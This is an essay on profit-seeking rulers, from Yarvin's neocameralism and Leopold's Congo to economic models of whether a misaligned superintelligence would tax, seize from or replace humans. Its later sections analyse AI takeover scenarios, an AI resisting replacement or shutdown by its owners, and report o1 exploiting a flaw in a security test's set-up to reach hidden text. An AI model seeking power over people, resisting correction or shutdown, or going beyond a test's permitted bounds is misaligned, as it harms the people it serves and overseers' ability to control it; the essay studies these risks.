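A ruler that wanted only money would have had no motive for the Holocaust, so perhaps someone could design a ruler whose greed protected its subjects. Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged about politics as Mencius Moldbug, tried to do this in 2007. He first imagined two rulers whom nobody could overthrow, then proposed a form of government meant to give a real state similar incentives.

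### An alien who wants gold

Yarvin introduced his first ruler, an alien named Fnargl, in the post *The magic of symmetric sovereignty*. Fnargl plans to rule Earth for a thousand years and then leave with as much gold as possible. No weapon can hurt him, and he can kill anyone, anywhere, by snapping his fingers. He has no other powers and no feelings about human beings.

Fnargl collects more gold by letting people do the work they do best and taxing them in gold than by forcing everyone to dig for it. Most people would make poor miners, and even good miners need food and tools. He also has reason to stop wars and theft, which waste what he could tax. Because his subjects cannot harm him, he has no reason to care what they say about him.

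Because Fnargl cares only about how much gold he leaves with, gold from year 900 is worth as much to him as gold today. Suppose, as before, that taxing yields 40 a year, while seizing everything yields 100 once and 5 a year afterwards. He collects 40,060 if he taxes for 999 years and seizes everything in the thousandth, but only 5,095 if he seizes everything in the first.

He also has no generals to pay and no rivals to fear, like the ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model who is strong enough to allow railways. Yarvin thought this security mattered a great deal. He argues, in a passage the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025), that Stalin and Mao ruled by terror because they had enemies and their hold on power was insecure.

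Even with his rule secure, Fnargl taxes at the revenue-maximising rate, and nobody can leave the planet to escape it. He has no reason to feed people who will never bring him more gold than they cost. In his last year he no longer needs to keep his subjects alive, so he can kill as many as it takes to make the others hand over what they have hidden.

### An island and a ring

Yarvin's *The Fnargland Grand Challenge* moves the problem to a new island, where the ruler has to attract its subjects. The island, 300 miles on each side, has risen from the North Atlantic. The reader finds a ring there that makes its wearer invulnerable and able to kill anyone on the island or in its coastal waters. The reader then founds a company, FnargCo, that owns the ring and the island, and has to maximise the company's value.

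FnargCo has no revenue until people move to the island, so it must offer them laws and taxes they prefer to those at home. Yarvin imagines a place so pleasant that almost everyone on Earth wants to live there. But he concedes that the company might earn more by admitting only a few very rich people. Competition for residents also does not help people who would cost a ruler more than they pay.

The ring protects the company from its residents, but the owners also need protection from whoever wears it. Yarvin imagines FnargCo incorporated in Delaware, with the ring kept in Switzerland when nobody needs it. This state therefore relies on two real ones to protect its shareholders, and the wearer could still refuse to give the ring back.

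### A country with shareholders

Neocameralism is Yarvin's proposal for running a state for profit. He named it after cameralism, the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great of Prussia, which held that well-governed states tend to prosper. In *Against political freedom*, he describes the state as a business that owns a country. Investors hold tradable shares, each with one vote and an equal claim on the profit. They elect a board, which hires and dismisses the managers. Residents are the customers and have no vote. In a passage quoted by the Seasteading Institute, which promotes new communities at sea, Yarvin says the owners would run such a republic "for the exclusive benefit of its shareholders".

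Tradable shares can solve the problem of short horizons. Suppose the state makes a profit of 25 a year and investors want a 5 per cent return, so its shares are worth 500 in total. A manager proposes to confiscate some orchards, which would bring in 50 now but frighten other owners and reduce profit by 5 in every later year. The lost profit is worth 100 today, so the confiscation would make the shareholders poorer by 50. Even a shareholder who planned to sell next week would object, because buyers would pay less for his shares. As long as buyers can see the damage, a shareholder has a reason to protect revenue he will never collect, whereas a king has a reason to protect revenue after his death only if he cares about his heir.

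Trading could also remove a bad ruler. Econlib (2008) gives the example of Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, who was trying to hold on to power and take what he could while it lasted. If his government had been a company, investors could have bid for it. At a 5 per cent return, a state that earned 10 a year under him would be worth 200, and one that could earn 30 under better managers would be worth 600. A bid of 400 would leave buyers and sellers better off, provided the old managers left.

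Yarvin suggests a property tax as the state's only revenue. Each owner declares a price for his property, pays tax on it and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Suppose a house would sell for 100 and the tax is 5 per cent a year. Declaring 150 raises the owner's tax from 5 to 7.5, while declaring 60 lowers it to 3 but lets anyone buy the house for 60. The system is cheap to run but hard on people who are attached to their homes. A widow who would not move for less than 200 has to pay 10 a year to avoid being forced to sell for less.

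Because a contract fixes the tax rate, the state can raise its revenue only by making property more valuable, so Yarvin expects it to avoid anything that makes the country a worse place to live or work. The strength of this incentive depends on the rate. Suppose living in a house is worth 10 a year and buyers want a 5 per cent return. At a tax of 5 per cent, the house sells for 100, and its owner pays 5 a year in tax and keeps 5. If a park raises the yearly value to 12, the price rises to 120 and the tax to 6. The state receives half the benefit, so by Olson's reciprocal rule it builds the park only if the benefit is at least twice the cost.

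At a tax of 1 per cent, the state would receive only a sixth of the benefit and would not pay for a park worth less than six times its cost. At 15 per cent it would receive three quarters, but the house would sell for only 50, so nobody would spend 80 to build one. A low fixed rate, like any cap on taxes, weakens the state's motive to spend. Yarvin's tax also gives the state no reason to provide benefits that do not affect property prices.

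The contract that fixes the rate also needs someone to enforce it. In *How Dawkins got pwned (part 6)* (2007), Yarvin describes formalism, his wider philosophy, as a system in which the only sin is to break one's own promise, and neocameralism as formalism applied to politics. He expects the state to keep its word because trust takes a long time to rebuild and its share price would fall if it broke its own laws. This is the argument from reputation, which fails most often in wars and other emergencies.

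### Who could dismiss an armed manager?

Econlib objects that neocameralism only moves the problem of violence into the company, where people would still have reason to fight for control. An ordinary company's owners do not have to fight because there is a government above them, which a sovereign company lacks. Alexander points out that if Apple's chief executive kept all the profit for himself, the United States government would stop him.

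The managers would be strongly tempted to ignore the board and keep all the profit. If they own 2 per cent of a state worth 500, their shares are worth 10, and they would gain another 490 by taking the rest. The better they had run the country, the more they would gain by stealing it. Shareholders who feared this would expect to collect profits for less time, so they would have more reason to approve the seizure of the orchards.

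Yarvin proposes a cryptographic lock on every government weapon, down to small arms, so that none can fire without an authorised code. If the chief executive rebelled, the board could use a higher-level key to disable his troops' weapons and leave loyal troops armed. Alexander suggests that the directors could live abroad, or that the system could hide their names and votes, so that the chief executive could not torture the key out of them.

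The blog post *checked power* (2016) defends neocameralism but says that enforcing shareholders' votes "absolutely requires" the locks. It quotes Yarvin's statement that no such state could have existed before the twenty-first century because the technology was missing. The blogger doubts that the locks would be practical, so he tends to favour rule by something like a family business.

The managers would also employ the engineers who maintained the weapons' locks, and could have the locks altered or buy unlocked weapons before the board suspected anything. If the locks worked, the people with the highest key would be the real rulers, and nobody could restrain them. Holders of 51 per cent of the shares are due 12.75 of the yearly profit of 25, but they could vote to keep all of it. A minority shareholder in an ordinary company could sue, but in this state the majority would control the courts.

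Alexander collected sixteen conditions from Yarvin's early writing that a new regime was supposed to meet. Several concern how it should come to power. For example, it must not begin as an ordinary democratic party, because Yarvin thought populist dictatorships ended in disaster. The conditions closest to the argument about revenue are locked weapons, control by shareholders, profits paid out as dividends, and a board that can dismiss the executive. Alexander judged that Donald Trump's administration, which Yarvin has supported, met none of the sixteen. Yarvin has also argued that a president should have a chief executive's powers, but without the other conditions the country would have an autocrat with no owners to restrain him.

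### Customers who cannot refuse

The legal scholar and computer scientist Nick Szabo objected on Yarvin's blog that the people who run a sovereign state have different incentives from those who run a firm. Suppose a restaurant could earn 30 by serving a customer or 200 by robbing him. It serves him because the police would punish a robbery and he can eat elsewhere. A sovereign controls the police, and its residents may have nowhere else to go. The profit motive, which improves the restaurant, could therefore make the state better at robbing its residents.

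Yarvin replied to Szabo, who favours limited government, in *Limited government as antipropertarian idealism* (2007). His general argument against legal limits is that a government can abandon them whenever that becomes profitable. This is a fair objection to limits that no one can enforce. But in England after 1688, Parliament and the king's creditors had enough power of their own to penalise him for breaking promises. Under neocameralism, only the shareholders would have such power.

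The economist Edward Stringham has described private communities that provide their own law for profit, and Econlib (2009) compares the idea to Yarvin's. Residents would be safest if such a community were inside an existing country, whose courts could protect them from the owner. In an independent community, they would have to rely on their freedom to leave, and Yarvin did want many small states with few barriers between them.

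However, a profit-seeking state might forbid its residents to leave. Yarvin answered this objection by asking readers to imagine what such a ban would do to property values, or how profitable it had been for North Korea. The blog post *Reading Moldbug* (2015) quotes this reply and finds it unpersuasive.

A state run for profit has reason to let residents leave while its city is growing. Suppose 50 taxpayers arrive each year and 20 leave. A ban on leaving would deter newcomers, and the city would lose its net gain of 30. In a declining city, where 10 arrive and 100 leave, a ban would avoid a net loss of 90 taxpayers a year. It would also support property values, because the people kept there would still need homes. The state's incentive to ban leaving is therefore strongest when residents most want to leave.

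North Korea's ban on emigration may be profitable for its rulers even though the country is poor. The ban is only one possible cause of that poverty, since the country has also abolished most private business and spent heavily on weapons. A ruler can also gain from captive workers even if they produce less than free ones, as Russian landowners did from serfs. North Korea's rulers have lived in luxury and kept power for three generations.

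### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company had much of the structure Yarvin recommends. Investors traded its shares in London and elected 24 directors, who appointed the men who ran its business in India. In August 1765, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II gave the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, after it had defeated him and his allies in battle. Robert Clive, the Company's governor in Bengal, told the directors to expect 25 million rupees a year in revenue. He expected a profit of 12.2 million rupees, or about £1.65 million, after paying for the army and administration, an allowance for Bengal's prince and a tribute to the emperor.

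Four years later the rains failed, and a famine followed. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought it had killed at least a third of the population, which would be about ten million people. Some modern historians put the toll nearer one or two million. The Company waived less than 5 per cent of the land tax in the year the harvest failed, then raised the tax by 10 per cent for the next. Hastings reported the following net collections from Bengal.

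| Year | Net revenue, in millions of rupees |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 15.3 |
| 1769–70, when the harvest failed | 13.1 |
| 1770–71, when most of the deaths occurred | 14.0 |
| 1771–72 | 15.7 |

The Company collected more after the famine than before it, from far fewer people. Hastings wrote that its collectors had kept the revenue up by force. They made survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled, so the heaviest demands fell on the villages that had lost the most people. The land recovered slowly. In 1789 the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, wrote that a third of the Company's territory was jungle where only wild animals lived.

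The East India Company had an encompassing interest in Bengal, but the men who collected its taxes had little stake in Bengal's future and behaved more like roving bandits. The Company paid them small salaries and let them trade for themselves, so they went to India to make a fortune and go home. They had good reason to do so quickly, since the historian P. J. Marshall found that more than half of the Company's civil servants appointed to Bengal between 1707 and 1775 died in India. A parliamentary committee counted more than £2 million in presents that they and other Company men had received from Bengal's princes and nobles in the years around Clive's conquest.

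The shareholders could not easily correct them. A letter took about six months to reach London and the reply took as long, so the directors could not control famine policy in time. Many investors also valued their votes for reasons other than profit. A director could give a friend's son a post in India, and in the 1760s rival groups divided large holdings among friends to win elections. These voters could gain more from the jobs than from a higher share price, contrary to Yarvin's assumption that shareholders will choose whoever raises the value of their shares.

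The Company was nearly bankrupt by 1772. It could not repay its loans from the Bank of England, and it cut its dividend from 12.5 to 6 per cent and borrowed £1.4 million from the government. The famine was only one cause, along with military spending, unsold tea and a banking crisis in Europe. Parliament then began to regulate the Company, an outside check that a sovereign company would not face.

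Better managers might have left more grain in the villages before prices rose, but even a patient owner might not have paid to save people at the height of the famine. Bengal's net revenue came to less than one rupee per person a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, one rupee a year starting next year is worth 9 rupees today. In June 1770 a rupee bought only about three kilograms of rice in some districts, so keeping one person alive for four months on 400 grams a day would have cost about 16 rupees. The Company failed the check on horizons because its agents were impatient, but many of its subjects would also have failed the check on what they were worth, because saving them would have cost more than the revenue they could be expected to bring in.

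In 1793 the Company promised Bengal's landholders that their tax would never rise. The promise gave them reason to clear the jungle, but it also removed the Company's stake in better harvests, since the Company would collect the same sum whatever the land produced. Yarvin's tax avoids this problem because it fixes the rate and lets the revenue grow.

### Leopold's Congo

Leopold II of Belgium came closer to owning a country outright. From 1885 he ruled the Congo Free State personally, independently of the Belgian government. It had no parliament, and no other local authority could dismiss him. He claimed all land he considered vacant, along with its ivory and wild rubber, and in 1892 he granted large areas to private companies whose profits the state shared.

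The companies set each village a quota of rubber. Their armed guards took women hostage until the men delivered the rubber, and flogged or killed people who fell short. Soldiers cut off hands to prove that they had not wasted ammunition. Killing, hunger, disease and lower birth rates reduced the population, but nobody had counted it beforehand, so estimates of the fall range from about one million to ten million or more.

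The rubber trade in King Leopold's Congo was very profitable. According to Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), ABIR, one of the largest companies, spent 1.35 francs to gather a kilogram of rubber and ship it to Antwerp, where it sold for up to 10 francs. The historian Jules Marchal estimated that Leopold made at least 220 million francs from the Congo.

Paying fair wages might have kept the business going longer, but Leopold had reason to think the high prices would not last. Planters in Asia were growing rubber trees, which take years to mature but would then produce rubber more cheaply than collectors could gather it in the forest. Suppose fair wages would have cut the profit from 8.65 to 4.65 francs a kilogram, and that forced collection destroyed the vines in six years. The figures below are for a village yielding 1,000 kilograms a year, with a discount factor of 0.9.

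| How long rubber stays profitable | Value of forced collection | Value of paid collection |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | 40,500 francs | 46,500 francs |
| Ten years | 40,500 francs | 30,300 francs |

A long reign protects subjects only if they will still be worth taxing in the later years. A patient owner would have paid wages if rubber had stayed profitable for ever, but with only ten good years ahead he would use force, even if he expected to rule for life. ABIR's rubber output peaked at about 950 tonnes in 1903, then collapsed as the vines ran out and people rebelled or fled.

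Leopold's revenue depended on people's labour but hardly at all on their prosperity. A ruler who taxes income has reason to care about every crop and trade, but under a rubber quota, any time villagers spent farming was a loss to the company. The villages grew less food, and the companies had no stake in that harvest. People also had little chance of finding a better ruler, because the companies did not compete for workers and armed guards pursued those who fled.

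*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero, 2021) examines the companies' long-term effects by comparing villages just inside the borders of the northern concessions with villages just outside them. The state had drawn those borders around river basins before it knew much about the land, so the two groups should have started out much alike. More than a century later, people inside the former concessions had less education, less wealth and worse health.

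They also conducted surveys and experiments near one of the old borders. The companies had used village chiefs to enforce the quotas. Chiefs inside the former concessions are still more likely than those outside to have inherited their position and less likely to have been elected, and they provide fewer public goods. But people there trust one another more and are more willing to share income, perhaps because they had to rely on each other. The comparison probably understates the harm of Leopold's rule, because the villages outside the concessions were also part of his state.

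Yarvin could reply that Leopold had no board above him and no fixed tax, and that foreign powers could take the Congo from him. Belgium did take it over in 1908, after an international campaign against the atrocities. The Belgian state accepted the colony's debts and granted the king 50 million francs, so he profited even from losing it. But the Congo weakens Yarvin's claim that terror comes mainly from insecurity at home. Leopold's agents used terror to collect rubber, and a more secure owner could have done the same while it was profitable.

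### Singapore and Dubai

Yarvin's own examples, Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong, are more attractive. He praised the quality of their "customer service" but did not think any of them came near his ideal. None has tradable shares or a board that investors can use to dismiss the government.

Singapore passes several of the checks. It has no oil, so its revenue depends on skilled people and on foreign companies that could move elsewhere. The state owns most of the land and earns more from it when the city prospers. One party has governed since 1959, which lets its leaders plan far ahead. But Singapore also holds elections, which give the government a political reason to respond to residents as well as a financial one. After the ruling party's share of the vote fell to about 60 per cent in 2011, the government built more public housing and tightened immigration.

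Dubai's ruling family runs the city somewhat like a business and competes hard for residents and investment. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, and most of them need a job or enough wealth to stay. When a foreign labourer becomes too old to work, he usually has to go home, where his family or another government must support him.

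## Would the argument protect people from a far stronger AI?

A foreign worker whom Dubai no longer needs can usually go home to another country. An AI far stronger than every government might leave people with nowhere to go, and nobody could overthrow it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to such a ruler and argues that even an AI with no concern for people would often have reason not to ruin them (Thompson, 2026).

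Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. Thompson supposes that someone builds an ASI whose goals differ from those its makers intended and that gives no weight to human welfare. He also expects it to seek resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. In his example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible needs zinc, which it can buy from the people who own it or steal. Thompson then supposes that people lose their defences one at a time.

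### When people can punish it

In the mildest case, governments can still fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. Suppose it would gain 10 by buying the zinc and 30 by stealing it unpunished, but would lose 20 overall if people punished the theft. It buys the zinc if it expects punishment. People will punish the theft only if they would lose less by doing so than they would from the theft itself. If they would lose 40 from the theft and 15 from punishing it, the threat is believable. If they would lose 60 from punishing it, the AI expects them to put up with the theft, so it steals.

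Thompson accepts that people may tolerate minor thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. But an AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If each theft costs people 10 and punishing it costs them 15, no single theft is worth punishing, yet twenty thefts would cost them 200. People would need a policy of punishing small thefts even at a loss. They would also need to catch the AI often enough, because with these figures it gains by stealing whenever its chance of punishment is below 40 per cent.

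### When AIs compete

Next, Thompson imagines several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area. No government can punish them, but people can move to another area and take part of their zinc production with them. The local AI can steal everything, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people stay. If it steals, people leave for good and its later revenue falls. Whether the AI steals or skims depends on the same tax-or-seize condition that applied to human rulers. With the earlier figures, it skims if its discount factor is above about 0.63.

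Competition therefore does not stop an impatient AI from robbing people once, though the survivors can then leave if a rival wants them and will take less. Thompson suggests a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. The AIs could also agree not to compete for people, as human rulers can, and he treats AIs that do this as a single monopolist.

Competition between AIs could even make things worse for people. If machines would use farmland more profitably than people do, an AI that left the land to people would grow more slowly than a rival that took it. The rival might eventually become strong enough to conquer the first AI.

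### When one AI has no rivals

If people cannot leave, the AI in effect owns everything they will ever produce. This gives it an encompassing interest in their output, so a patient AI taxes them but leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson expects an ASI to be very patient because it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. Like Fnargl, it can collect taxes for a long time and has no reason to fear its subjects.

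A long-lived AI can still be impatient, because how much it values later revenue also depends on what it could do with resources today. If it can double whatever it invests each year, 100 now is worth as much to it as 200 next year. Its discount factor is then 0.5, the level at which the ruler in the earlier example seized everything. A fast-growing AI might therefore strip people of their property even if it expects to exist for a million years.

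Thompson suggests that the AI might commit to limits on what it takes, to encourage people to produce more. It could announce a fixed tax schedule, promise a fair procedure before any seizure, or cap its share. But nobody could punish it for breaking its word, the way Parliament and creditors could punish the English Crown. People could rely only on its concern for its reputation, which again requires the AI to be patient.

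He applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves people. The AI would give them food, healthcare and education if these increased their output, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. But this reasoning doesn't rule out profitable cruelty, such as that in Leopold's Congo.

### When the AI can take only once

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has no stake in people's future, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc and each expects only one chance to take it. Theft then seems certain, but people can refuse to produce anything worth stealing. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

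People move first. If they produce plenty of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need to live, the AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will make later. Suppose the later zinc would be worth 40 to the AI, net of the price, while ignoring people and working on something else would be worth 30. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the waiting period is at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores people, and they live at subsistence. Once paid, people deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI will take whatever they have.

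The AI could also take back its payment. If it pays with machines, it can collect the zinc and then seize the machines. Advance payment works better with things people can use up before they deliver the zinc, such as food, or with knowledge, such as the formula for a vaccine.

Threats are a more serious difficulty. Thompson's AI can steal, trade or ignore people, but it cannot force them to work. Leopold's companies took hostages to make people gather rubber. If an AI could hurt people easily, refusing to produce would give them little protection.

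### Three failures at once

| People's position | What restrains the AI | When the restraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish it | The cost of punishment | Punishing costs people more than the theft |
| They can move to a rival AI | The loss of later revenue when they leave | The AI is impatient, or no rival would take less |
| They cannot leave | The loss of later revenue when they stop producing | The AI is impatient |
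| The AI can take only once | There is little to steal until it pays | The AI would rather ignore people than wait |

Thompson's payoffs do not quite support his claim that people do worse in each successive case. When advance payment succeeds, people receive the full benefit of voluntary trade, which they never receive under a monopolist's tax.

He concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires three things together: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He also warns that making AIs short-sighted to make them safer may backfire.

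The three protections are not equally strong, however. Credible punishment can deter even an impatient AI, but the ability to leave cannot, because such an AI would rob people before they left. Once an AI is too strong to punish, people depend mainly on its patience, and a patient AI protects them only if their output is worth having.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson explains in a footnote that he expects human output to keep its value because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that a producer can gain by specialising in the work for which it gives up least, even if someone else is better at everything.

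Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 machine designs or 50 kilograms of zinc, while a person can make either 1 design or 5 kilograms of zinc. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up 2 designs for each kilogram of zinc it makes, while a person gives up only a fifth of a design.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 50 kilograms of zinc or 100 designs, while ten people together can make either 50 kilograms of zinc or 10 designs. If the people make the zinc and the AI trades them one design per kilogram, the AI ends up with the zinc and 50 designs, instead of only the zinc. Each person gets 5 designs instead of the 1 he could have made alone. An AI that taxes people can take part of this gain without giving anything in return, so Thompson sees the gain as the source of its tax base.

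The gain does not disappear just because the AI improves. If it became ten times faster at both tasks, it would still have to give up 2 designs to produce a kilogram of zinc. People can therefore have something to sell to an AI that is better than they are at every job.

But comparative advantage guarantees only that a person who trades freely does no worse than he would by working for himself, and he may not be able to feed himself that way, especially without land. If he depends on wages, an employer will pay him no more than a machine would cost for the same work. If a machine can do a day's work for 3 and a day's food costs 5, both sides could still gain from a wage of 2, but the worker could not live on it.

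### Horses, land and sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024), and illustrates it with two countries that trade hot dogs and buns. But he objects that the arithmetic assumes the workers will go on existing, and points out that it did not protect horses after cars arrived.

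Suppose a horse does work worth 8 a day and its feed costs 5. Then lorries reduce the value of its work to 3. The horse can still do useful work, but its owner loses 2 a day by keeping it. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

Workers may also be worth less than the land they live on, as the farming household was when a sheep farmer could pay more for its field. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans and Native Americans. Both could gain from trade, but that did not guarantee that Europeans would profit more from trading than from taking Native Americans' land.

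A rough calculation shows how much an AI might gain from land that feeds people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so a person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. Suppose crops turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food and solar panels turn 20 per cent into electricity, which is roughly realistic. The crops that feed one person need 240 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day, from which panels could generate 48 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Once the AI had panels and machines, it would gain by leaving the land to the person only if the person could do more for the AI each day than machines could do with that electricity.

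Yudkowsky argues that having great wealth is not a reason to give any of it away, in reply to people who expect an AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system contains so much more energy. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose only that share of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, would be about $77. He could easily afford to give that to a stranger, but he has no particular reason to do so.

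People might not be able to buy the sunlight either. Arnault might enjoy a biscuit enough to pay $77 for it, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one elsewhere for less. Similarly, an AI that can make something cheaply has no reason to buy it from people at a price they could live on.

An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare Earth, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but he doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI want this. The AI would also be sparing people because it valued them, so the argument from revenue would no longer be what protects them.

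A slight concern for people might also be too weak to protect them early on. The AI would start on Earth, and until it could collect energy in space, the land and electricity people use might be a large share of the resources it could reach. Leaving these to people would then mean giving up far more than one part in two billion of its income.

An AI might instead want only a limited amount. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) describes a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Even there, a superintelligence leaves something for people if it doesn't want everything. Thompson reports that Gans also argues an AI might avoid seizing everything because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it could not control.

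Yudkowsky expects delegation to have the opposite effect. An AI with modest aims might build a much more ambitious one, just as a lazy person might build a hard-working servant. This disagreement depends partly on whether the first AI could control its helpers. Thompson assumes that it could, so the restraint Gans describes would not protect people in Thompson's model.

Yudkowsky also argues that companies will keep building AIs that pursue their goals hard, because these solve more difficult problems and earn more money. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's set-up, used it to start a new copy of the program, and read the hidden text it had been told to find. This is good evidence that training can make a model persist at an assigned task, but it does not show that o1 wanted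 unlimited resources.

### Which resource is scarce?

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that whether people would share the fate of horses may depend on what the AI is short of. Unlike Yudkowsky, they think trade between people and AIs could last long after AIs become better at every job.

People need energy to live, but not computer chips. Suppose a server needs repair. A robot could do the job with chip time worth 100 and electricity worth 1, while a person would need food and other necessities worth 5. An AI that is short of chips would gain by hiring the person at any wage below 101, so the person could live very well. If chips became so plentiful that the robot's chip time was worth only 1, the AI would pay at most 2, which is less than the person needs to live.

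Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope AI will instead remain short of something that people do not consume. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it would always have a use for more chips and might hire people to look after its servers. In return, people could ask for vaccine formulas, which the AI could easily provide.

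A shortage of chips may not last, however, because an AI can use energy, land and materials to make more. It has reason to do so as long as another chip is worth more than it costs to make. As it built more chips, it could instead run short of energy and land, which people also need. Trade would protect people for longer if chip factories were slow to build or needed human skills that machines could not easily copy.

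Salib and Goldstein add that people might remain better at some tasks, such as delicate work with their hands. More speculatively, they suggest that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain jobs. And if AIs were too expensive to hire for ordinary work, people would go on hiring one another. In all these cases, people would still need to keep enough land and energy to live on.

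### Replacing the taxpayers

Human rulers may neglect people whose work they no longer need, and an AI could go further and replace them with machines. In Thompson's model, the monopolist can trade with people, tax them or steal from them, but it cannot replace them. The following example, which is not Thompson's, adds that option.

Suppose taxing people yields 40 per period. Replacing them with machines costs 200 once, and the machines yield 45 per period, starting immediately. The table compares these choices with seizing everything, which yields 100 now and 5 in each later period.

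| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of seizing | Value of replacing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 105 | −110 | Seizes |
| 0.9 | 400 | 145 | 250 | Taxes |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 595 | 4,300 | Replaces |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 5 a period is worth 50 today, so the AI does not spend 200 to get it. At 0.99 it is worth 500, so the AI does. The AI taxes people only if its discount factor is between about 0.63 and 0.975. A less patient AI seizes instead of taxing, and a more patient one spends the 200 now for a small gain that lasts for ever.

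Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs therefore needs qualifying, because making an AI more patient protects people only while their work is worth more than the best alternative use of what they consume. If machines would yield less than 40, even a perfectly patient AI would keep taxing people. If machines would yield even slightly more than 40, a patient enough AI would replace people, whatever the one-off cost.

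Cheaper machines would lead even a less patient AI to replace people. If replacing people cost 50 instead of 200, the AI would do so at any discount factor above 0.9. It could also replace them gradually, starting with those who occupied valuable land or paid little tax.

An AI might delay replacing people if it expected the cost to fall. Suppose that replacing them costs 200 now but will cost 100 next period. At a discount factor of 0.99, replacing them now is worth 4,300, while taxing them for one more period and then replacing them is worth about 4,400. The AI therefore waits, and in the meantime it benefits from keeping people healthy and productive, so treating them well would not show that it intended to keep them.

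People might try to raise the cost of replacing them. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if the AI took over. If this raised the cost from 200 to 400, the AI would not replace people unless its discount factor was above 0.9875. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would still replace them. An AI might also keep some people in case its machines failed, but it would probably need far fewer than eight billion.

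People would also find it hard to know which choice the AI favoured. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models people who can still shut an AI down and must decide whether to trust it. Trust and cooperation can last only if the AI would lose by confronting them. In the replacement example, confrontation would leave the AI 150 worse off at a discount factor of 0.9, but 300 better off at 0.99, where it is more patient. People who could not tell how patient the AI was might shut down one that would have kept cooperating, or trust one that would stop.

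### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to make cooperation worthwhile before AIs become strong enough to take over. They propose that the law let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as it already lets companies do. They intend these rights mainly to protect people.

Under present law, AI companies own their systems and can switch them off or change their goals. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner would prefer one with 80 per cent overlap. The AI therefore expects its owner to replace it and has reason to resist. Threatening further punishment does little to deter an AI that already expects the owner to shut it down.

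In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and the AI each decide whether to attack. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A legal right not to be shut down would not solve this problem. People could not credibly promise to honour it as the AI grew stronger, and anything the AI gained from it would be a loss to people. A contract not to fight would not be credible either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce many small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a new vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more to each than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking.

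That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the sides trade often enough or are patient enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, 100 exchanges a year forever are worth only about 2,800 today, so attacking still yields more. A thousand a year are worth about 28,000. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, which would easily meet this condition.

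Peace also depends on what each side expects the other to do. If people expect an attack, they still do better by attacking, because they get 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each prefers it only if the chance that the other will attack is below 50 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, the limit rises to about 83 per cent. Legal rights therefore make peace possible, but the two sides could still go to war out of fear, even if neither wanted to.

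The model is less reassuring about an AI far stronger than people. In the model, both sides get a low payoff when both attack because they damage each other, but a superintelligence might win almost unharmed. Victory also ends the gains from exchange in the model, but an AI that could replace people would go on producing after it won. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer.

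They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, because a sudden increase in an AI's power could make other promises harder to believe. They also oppose rights to reproduce and to privacy. Their proposal therefore works best while AIs and people can still seriously harm each other. The proposal could also strengthen the punishments in Thompson's mildest case, because a fine can deter only an AI that has something to lose.

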